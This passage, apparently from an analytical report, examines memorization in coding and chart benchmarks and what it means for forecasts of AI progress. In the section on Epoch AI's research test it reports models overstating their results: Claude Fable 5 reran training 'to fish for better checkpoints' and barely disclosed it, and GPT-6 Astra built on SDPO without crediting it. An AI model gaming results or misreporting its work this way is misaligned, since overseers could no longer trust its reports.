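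OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training, but it doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong signs of memorization. It also excluded reasoning models from the probe. The results therefore show what models can reproduce on request, but not how often a model that works through a task at length relies on memorized material. The audit's clearest evidence of such reliance is the `edit_only` case, which is a single task.

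### Flaws in the replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The same probe had found fewer and milder signs of memorization on SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch from it.

OpenAI has since withdrawn that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate team of engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

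Some flaws make tasks easier. The main flaw in about 4% of tasks according to the agents, and 9% according to the engineers, was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Most of the other flaws make tasks harder, because the tests require unstated details or the issue is misleading. The agents counted about 170 of these harder tasks. A model that failed all of them could score at most 77% (561 of 731), so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some. It may have recalled the missing details, inferred them from the surrounding code, or passed by luck. For example, the function name `get_annotation` from SWE-bench Verified isn't hard to guess after seeing the existing function `get_visibility` in the same file.

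### Rescoring without suspicious tasks

About six weeks after OpenAI's first audit, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Mythos Preview, which means it failed about 30 of the 500 tasks in an average run. Even if all of those failures were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed, it passed at least 51 of them. OpenAI had described those tasks as extremely difficult or impossible. Either Mythos Preview recalled some of the missing details, or it was very good at guessing them, or OpenAI's description was too strong.

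Anthropic looked for memorization by having a Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the patch was memorized. The Claude model looked for signs such as distinctive comments, or identical code where a programmer could have written something else, and was instructed to ignore similarities that any competent solution would have. A simpler program also flagged long comments that matched word for word.

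In one case, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution, but at the end it seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduced its exact helper functions. This recall added nothing to the score if the model's own solution would have passed, but it may have determined the result if the hidden tests depended on something in the gold patch.

Anthropic then removed suspicious tasks and scored the models again. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, it removed every task where any model's patch had a memorization probability above 0.7. This cut 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and the lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. The last column below shows what the lead would be if it had narrowed by the full 3.5 points.

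| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Lead | Lead after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 points | at least 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% | 9.5 | at least 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | at least 20.9 |

Anthropic repeated this across the full range of thresholds, and Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead throughout, though the results became erratic when fewer than about 30 tasks were left. Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain the improvement. But it acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder tasks, because the older models' scores fell when the flagged tasks were put back and Mythos Preview's did not.

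The comparison tests the improvement between the two models, not either model's score. If both had memorized the same fix and the auditor missed it, both would get credit for the task and the gap between their scores would not change.

### Whether a weak detector could produce the same result

kmdupr33, in *anthropic-error*, published code for a simulation in which a new model's entire lead comes from memorization, yet filtering barely reduces it. The older model solves 80% of 500 tasks. The new one solves the same tasks plus half of the rest, all from memory, which gives it a lead of 10 points. Each task gets a random memorization probability, and the tasks that the new model memorized get a higher one. The detector therefore works, but not very well.

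However, the code filters each model using only that model's own probabilities, so the two models end up with scores on different sets of tasks. When the filter removes a task that the new model memorized, the older model often keeps it and still gets it wrong. Anthropic scored all the models on the same tasks. Making that change to the simulation gives a very different result, as these average leads show:

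| Filter threshold | Each model on its own tasks | Both models on the same tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 2.7 |

With both models on the same tasks, the filter removes more than half of the false lead at a threshold of 0.7, so the simulation doesn't reproduce what Anthropic found. But the underlying objection is sound, because a worse detector would remove less of the lead. A detector that assigned probabilities at random would leave the lead at about 10 points at every threshold.

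Even if the whole 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified came from memorization, a 9.6-point lead could remain after filtering if Anthropic's auditor caught only about a third of the memorized solutions. A 13.1-point lead is about 65 tasks. Suppose the filter removed 60 tasks and the lead fell to 9.6 points. On the remaining 440 tasks, that lead is about 42 tasks, so the filter would have caught only about 23 of the 65 memorized solutions.

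Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect but doesn't say what share of memorized solutions they catch. They look mainly for copied text, so they could easily miss a case where the model remembered only a parameter name like `edit_only`. Anthropic could measure this share by training a model on some of the gold patches and running the auditor on its solutions.

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview made similar gains on internal coding benchmarks that are not in any training data. This is better evidence against memorization, but outsiders can't check it. The model's large gain on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, held after its training data ended, makes a real improvement in coding more plausible. Memorization probably added some points to the 93.9% but is unlikely to account for most of the lead.

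### Changed questions about charts

Anthropic used variants to check another benchmark, CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. It had filtered the benchmark's images out of the pretraining data, but when it searched that data for distinctive answers, it found most of the question-and-answer pairs as text.

Its researchers changed the question or the chart by hand in 100 of the items so that the answer was different. For example, a question about the second-highest line in a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the changed versions than on the originals. If memorized answers had been adding much to their scores, they should have scored lower on the changed versions.

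All three models may have improved because the changed questions were slightly easier, which could hide a small effect of memorization. Anthropic describes the difficulty as approximately equal but doesn't report testing this on people or on a model that hadn't seen the originals. With 100 items, a score of about 86% also has a standard error of 3.5 points. Memorization is therefore unlikely to have inflated the scores by much, but it could have added a few points.

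Mythos Preview took this test with reasoning on, as it did for the reported score, so the comparison is a reasonable check on that score. The comparison doesn't show whether the model had memorized the answers, because reasoning can hide memorization.

Anthropic published no score for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. Many of the images were in the training data, mostly from textbooks and homework sites, and few of the questions would be easy to rewrite as variants of the same difficulty.

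### Coding benchmarks since the audits

Anthropic no longer reports SWE-bench Verified in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It still reports 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, above the 77% a model could reach without passing any of the tasks that OpenAI's agents judged unfairly hard. The card has no contamination section like the one for Mythos Preview, but it includes warnings about individual tests. For example, Anthropic says that the training data may include some of the papers behind the questions in the June 2026 edition of ArXivMath and that it hasn't checked.

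Models with web access can also find published answers during a test, so Anthropic still takes the precautions described earlier for Humanity's Last Exam.

Newer models still reproduce memorized fixes. Endor Labs, a software security company, ran Claude Fable 5 on its own benchmark of 200 coding tasks and confirmed what it calls cheating on 38 of them. In almost all of these cases, the model had memorized the fix from the original project, and the company says no instruction in the prompt can prevent this. The count doesn't show how many of the 38 tasks the model could have solved anyway.

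One alternative is to write the tasks from scratch, as the makers of DeepSWE did for its 113 long programming tasks. This leaves no published fix to memorize, but the tests can still be unfair. When Anthropic reviewed tasks that Fable 5.1 had failed, it found that the hidden tests were often written around a single solution and rejected others that were equally valid or more careful. This flaw can help a model that remembers the fix on SWE-bench Verified, but it can only lower a model's score on DeepSWE, where Fable 5.1 got 67.4%.

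## What the evidence means for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters want to know how fast benchmark scores are rising and how long the rise will continue, which a single result such as Mythos Preview's 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified can't show. Memorization therefore matters to them mainly when it changes the trend. It doesn't always do so, and it sometimes makes progress look slower than it is.

### How scores become forecasts

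The simplest forecast extends a line through the best scores on a benchmark. Because scores can't exceed 100%, forecasters often fit the line to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of problems solved. They can then say how many months ahead of the line a new model is. *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 blog post, does this for Mythos Preview.

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, between when every model fails it and when every model passes. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index, a statistical model gives each AI model one capability score and estimates each benchmark's difficulty using results from models that took several benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models'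 scores are meaningful.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates time horizons by timing skilled people on a set of software tasks and then fitting a curve to each model's results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Forecasters extrapolate from how often h doubles.

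Forecasters can also plot accuracy against test-time compute to estimate how well a model would perform with more compute. AISI, for example, charts how many steps of a simulated cyberattack a model completes at different token limits.

### Correcting a trend for recall

Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share m of a test and solves the rest with accuracy a. Its observed score is m + (1 − m)a, so

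a = (observed score − m) / (1 − m)

In a hypothetical example, one model scores 50% and recalls the answers to 10% of the questions, while a model released a year later scores 80% and recalls 30%. Their accuracies on the remaining questions are 0.4/0.9 = 44% and 0.5/0.7 = 71%. The real gain is 27 points instead of 30, so the tripling of recall accounts for only a tenth of the apparent progress.

If the newer model had also recalled 10%, its true accuracy would be 78% and the real gain 33 points. When both models recall the same share of answers, both scores rise but progress looks slower, because fewer problems remain on which better reasoning can raise the score. In this example, the observed gain would overstate the real one only if the newer model recalled more than about 22% of the answers.

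The formula assumes that recall is independent of ability, meaning that the model would do as well on the recalled problems as on the others if it had to solve them. The result changes a great deal if that is false:

| Problems the models recall | Older model's true accuracy | Newer model's true accuracy | Real gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only ones they could solve anyway | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
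| A random share | 44% | 71% | 27 |
| Only ones they couldn't solve | 40% | 50% | 10 |

Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K was close to the first row, since it could solve nearly all the problems when it reasoned in writing. SWE-bench Verified may be closer to the last row, because a model that can't guess a function name that the tests require can still recall it.

A recall gap is also smaller than m. On problems like those in the formula, the gap is m(1 − a), because recall adds nothing when the model would have answered correctly anyway. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math scored 45.8% on the GSM8K originals and 33.4% on the variants, so m is 0.124/0.666, or about 19%. With reasoning on, its accuracy was about 96%. If it still recalled the same share, recall would add less than 1 point, which is consistent with the gap disappearing.

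The formula doesn't help with soft contamination that teaches a model how to do one kind of test, as with Olmo 3 and the MuSR mysteries, because *a* rises too. A forecaster would need results on different tests to find out how general the improvement was.

Recall inflates measured time horizons, but it doesn't change their doubling time if β and the share of answers recalled, m, stay constant. A model that recalls 10% of the answers has a true accuracy of only 44% at its measured 50% horizon. If β is 1.2, its true horizon is 0.83 times the measured one, and this factor is the same for every model with that m and β. If m rises to 0.3, the factor falls to 0.47. If a measured horizon quadrupled in eight months while m rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the true horizon would have grown only 2.2-fold, and its doubling time would be about 7 months instead of 4.

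When a model recalls some answers immediately, its curve of accuracy against test-time compute starts higher and rises less, which makes extra computation seem less useful than it is. But if the model recalls a solution only after it starts writing, recall increases with the number of tokens, and some of the apparent gain from extra computation comes from recall.

A leak in one benchmark has less effect on an index that combines several. *How good is Mythos?* estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161.5, using SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified. Leaving out SWE-bench Pro lowered the estimate by 0.9 points, or roughly three weeks of progress at about 14 points a year. But leaving out one benchmark at a time wouldn't reveal a rise in recall across most of them.

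### Scores near the ceiling

Recall matters most when someone converts a very high score into a time horizon. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a forum commenter did this for SWE-bench Verified, estimating task lengths from when programmers had saved their code and using the typical slope of METR's curves. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% converted to a horizon of 6 hours, and Mythos Preview's 93.9% converted to 34.4 hours. The two announcements were 61 days apart, so the horizon would have doubled about every 24 days, compared with about four months on METR's own trend.

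The 13-point rise in the score has a large effect on the estimate because it cut the failure rate by two-thirds, from 19.2% to 6.1%. Small corrections to a score this high also have a large effect. Anthropic's memorization filter narrowed the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Subtracting 3.5 points from the 93.9% score and interpolating on the log-odds scale would cut the estimate from 34.4 hours to about 18.

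The commenter had never published the method, because SWE-bench Verified seemed to saturate at an unknown score well below 100%. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid, while OpenAI's later audit found flaws in at least 16%. Flawed tasks lower the estimated horizon, whereas recall raises it. If only 95% of the tasks could be solved fairly, a model that scored 93.9% without recall would have solved 98.8% of those, which implies a much longer horizon.

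The test also contains almost no long tasks. Brand and Denain report that the engineers who reviewed it expected only three of its 500 tasks to take more than four hours. A 34-hour horizon therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

*How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview ten months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Verified, but only about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro and 1.2 months ahead on Humanity's Last Exam without search. On CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, the model was on trend. The paper's overall estimate is a lead of one to two months. Part of the ten-month lead comes from the long plateau before it, but a forecaster who had used only SWE-bench Verified would have greatly overestimated the model's overall lead.

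SWE-bench Pro may be contaminated too. The blog post's estimates, read off Anthropic's graph, put the median memorization probability at 42% for SWE-bench Pro and 35% for SWE-bench Verified. Either the supposedly cleaner benchmark had leaked more, or the detector's probabilities are unreliable.

### Whether reasoning models sped up progress

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, though it warns that the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also reports that METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. To check that more frequent releases weren't being mistaken for faster progress, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways and compared eight kinds of trend, and its main conclusions held.

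The change in the ECI trend only roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that it came five months before OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A separate Epoch AI comparison more clearly supports reasoning as the explanation. After September 2024, the frontier rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But companies have since put much of their effort into reasoning models, so models without reasoning may have improved more slowly partly because they received less work.

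Progress may have sped up again. Globaia puts the frontier at 174, while Epoch scored Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at about 154. That would be a gain of around 20 points in a year, if Epoch hasn't changed the scale since.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a line of models improved steadily, its time horizon would rise quickly through that range, and a forecaster could mistake this for acceleration.

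The doubling time is otherwise fairly stable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

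Rising recall could explain some of the measured acceleration, especially if developers trained on more test-like problems as they expanded reinforcement learning. It can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek's R1 far outscored V3 on contests held after both models were released, and the later jump in olympiad proofs also came on new problems.

These clean results are mostly in mathematics, and contests change every year, so they don't measure progress consistently from 2022 onward. Recomputing the ECI from private tests and problems written after each model's cutoff would be a better check on the acceleration. That would require the same kinds of clean test for models from before and after 2024, which few benchmarks can provide.

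### How far reasoning can keep scaling

Even a real acceleration may not last. Reinforcement learning started with a small share of training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. Suppose it uses 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total triples. Its share would reach 11% after two years, 37% after three, and 100% before the end of the fourth. From then on, it could grow only as fast as the total.

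Some evidence suggests that early increases in reinforcement learning had moderate effects. Greenblatt had thought that much more of it might bring METR time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. He estimated that time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

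The dispute over pass@k also affects forecasts. If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model reliable on problems its base model already solves occasionally, the gains from training should slow as those problems run out, until a better base model occasionally solves new ones. Training that makes each step more reliable would let progress continue longer, particularly on tasks with many steps.

Test-time compute is limited by what someone will pay for an answer. In First Proof's third batch, one system solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, but it cost about 50 times as much. Comparing models by tokens can hide differences in cost. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did about equally well on AISI's cyber tests with the same token budget, but *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview cost four to five times as much per token. A company could therefore have run GPT-5.5 for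 much longer for the same money.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that recent progress rules out the view that computing limits would already be strongly holding back AI research, but that such limits could still appear later. He adds that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, in which case faster research wouldn't be enough without more training compute.

### Epoch AI's research test

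Forecasts of very fast progress usually assume that AI will soon do AI research itself. To test this assumption, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes.

Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, with no internet access, to improve on a strong existing method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had to propose ideas, write the code and run experiments. Sol's best method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch adjusted for slower training and excluded changes outside the task. That improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

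The models' reports suggested much better results. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method would eventually look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them.

Before Epoch finished the study, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO. It didn't credit the method in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Owen and Bye conclude that its score was "mostly driven by memorization". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments failed.

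Astra's training cutoff, unlike Sol's, came after the paper, so Astra started with most of the idea and the task became a test of implementation. A forecaster who drew a trend line from Sol's score to Astra's would mistake the difference for rapid progress in inventing methods. Any test based on rediscovering a published result will expire in this way, so Epoch needs a new paper for each generation of models.

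The models also had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one. None matched SDPO, even when they remembered the paper or Epoch gave them its text. One task based on one method can't show how often models would succeed at AI research in general. Owen and Bye themselves describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

Human researchers also use methods they read about in papers, and a model that could reliably apply last year's methods would speed up their work. But fully automating research would also require coming up with methods that aren't in any paper, and Astra's higher score is little evidence that it can do this.

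### The AI Futures Project's forecast and its critics

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, once relied heavily on time horizons to estimate how much computing progress would be needed for AI to replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead name two large weaknesses of this method: nobody knows which horizon, if any, would be long enough, and people disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. They now prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

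The project's November forecast depends mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their earlier model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%.

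They forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which they define as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. These are some of their estimates:

| Method | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
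| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Recall could affect the benchmark part of this evidence. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public case for acceleration centers on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Public models alone could fit a steady trend with one step up at Mythos Preview, but adding internal models shows a clear acceleration. Outsiders can't test those internal models for recall. METR also saw evidence that memorized answers wouldn't distort, such as training metrics and interviews, but says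 Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that progress is faster but doubts that AI caused most of the change. If Anthropic's computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast. He also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported speedups of up to 12 times. He calculates that if AI really made researchers 7 times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them than give up frontier AI.

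OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only 1.3 times. However, GPT-5.2 is itself useful for research, so this estimate leaves out part of what AI contributes. The true speedup is probably between this estimate and the one from the polls.

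Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with how AI performs inside companies. Converting the best ECI score in September 2026 into METR's units gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real internal work, which would be about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's. The gap is partly because METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic checks, while some requests from employees may be vague or impossible. The conversion from ECI to hours also adds error, and Anthropic's internal results may be better. Still, forecasts about real research should give considerable weight to the companies' internal measurements.

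Tests on other real work also show a gap, though a smaller one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met about 65% of the grading criteria on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test in which none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks favor work that is easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks.

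METR has started to test work that is harder to grade in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Leaked answers wouldn't explain this difference between kinds of task. A model can have a real, general skill in mathematics and programming without being skilled at choosing what to study.

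The November forecast therefore depends more on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to research judgment than on how many benchmark answers models have memorized. Even if recall had added a few months to the measured trend, correcting for it wouldn't settle the disagreement between Lifland's team and its critics.

### What to ask of a score

A forecaster can compare the dates when the problems and their solutions became public with the training cutoff of every model on the trend line. If older models were tested before the answers leaked and newer ones afterward, the share of the score that comes from memorization has probably risen, and the slope may overstate progress in reasoning. If all the models had similar access to the answers, the slope may be accurate or even too low.

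The developer should check for recall under the same conditions as the reported score, including whether the model could write out its reasoning. If the test includes unfair tasks, which problems the model recalled also matters, because a few memorized fixes can account for most of the successes beyond what the fair tasks alone allow.

Forecasters should also compare models tested with the same setup and budget. Brand and Denain found that the software around a model, which lets it read and edit files, can matter as much as the model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Epoch's tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own report, a larger gap than the one between many new models and their predecessors. A newer model may also score higher just because it had more tokens or more attempts.

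When a score is near the ceiling, forecasters should count the tasks that remain unsolved. On a 500-task test, raising a score from 94% to 96% means solving ten more tasks, but it cuts the failure rate by a third and can add many hours to an implied time horizon. If a handful of recalled or flawed tasks could produce the same change, the score can't support a forecast of a precise date.
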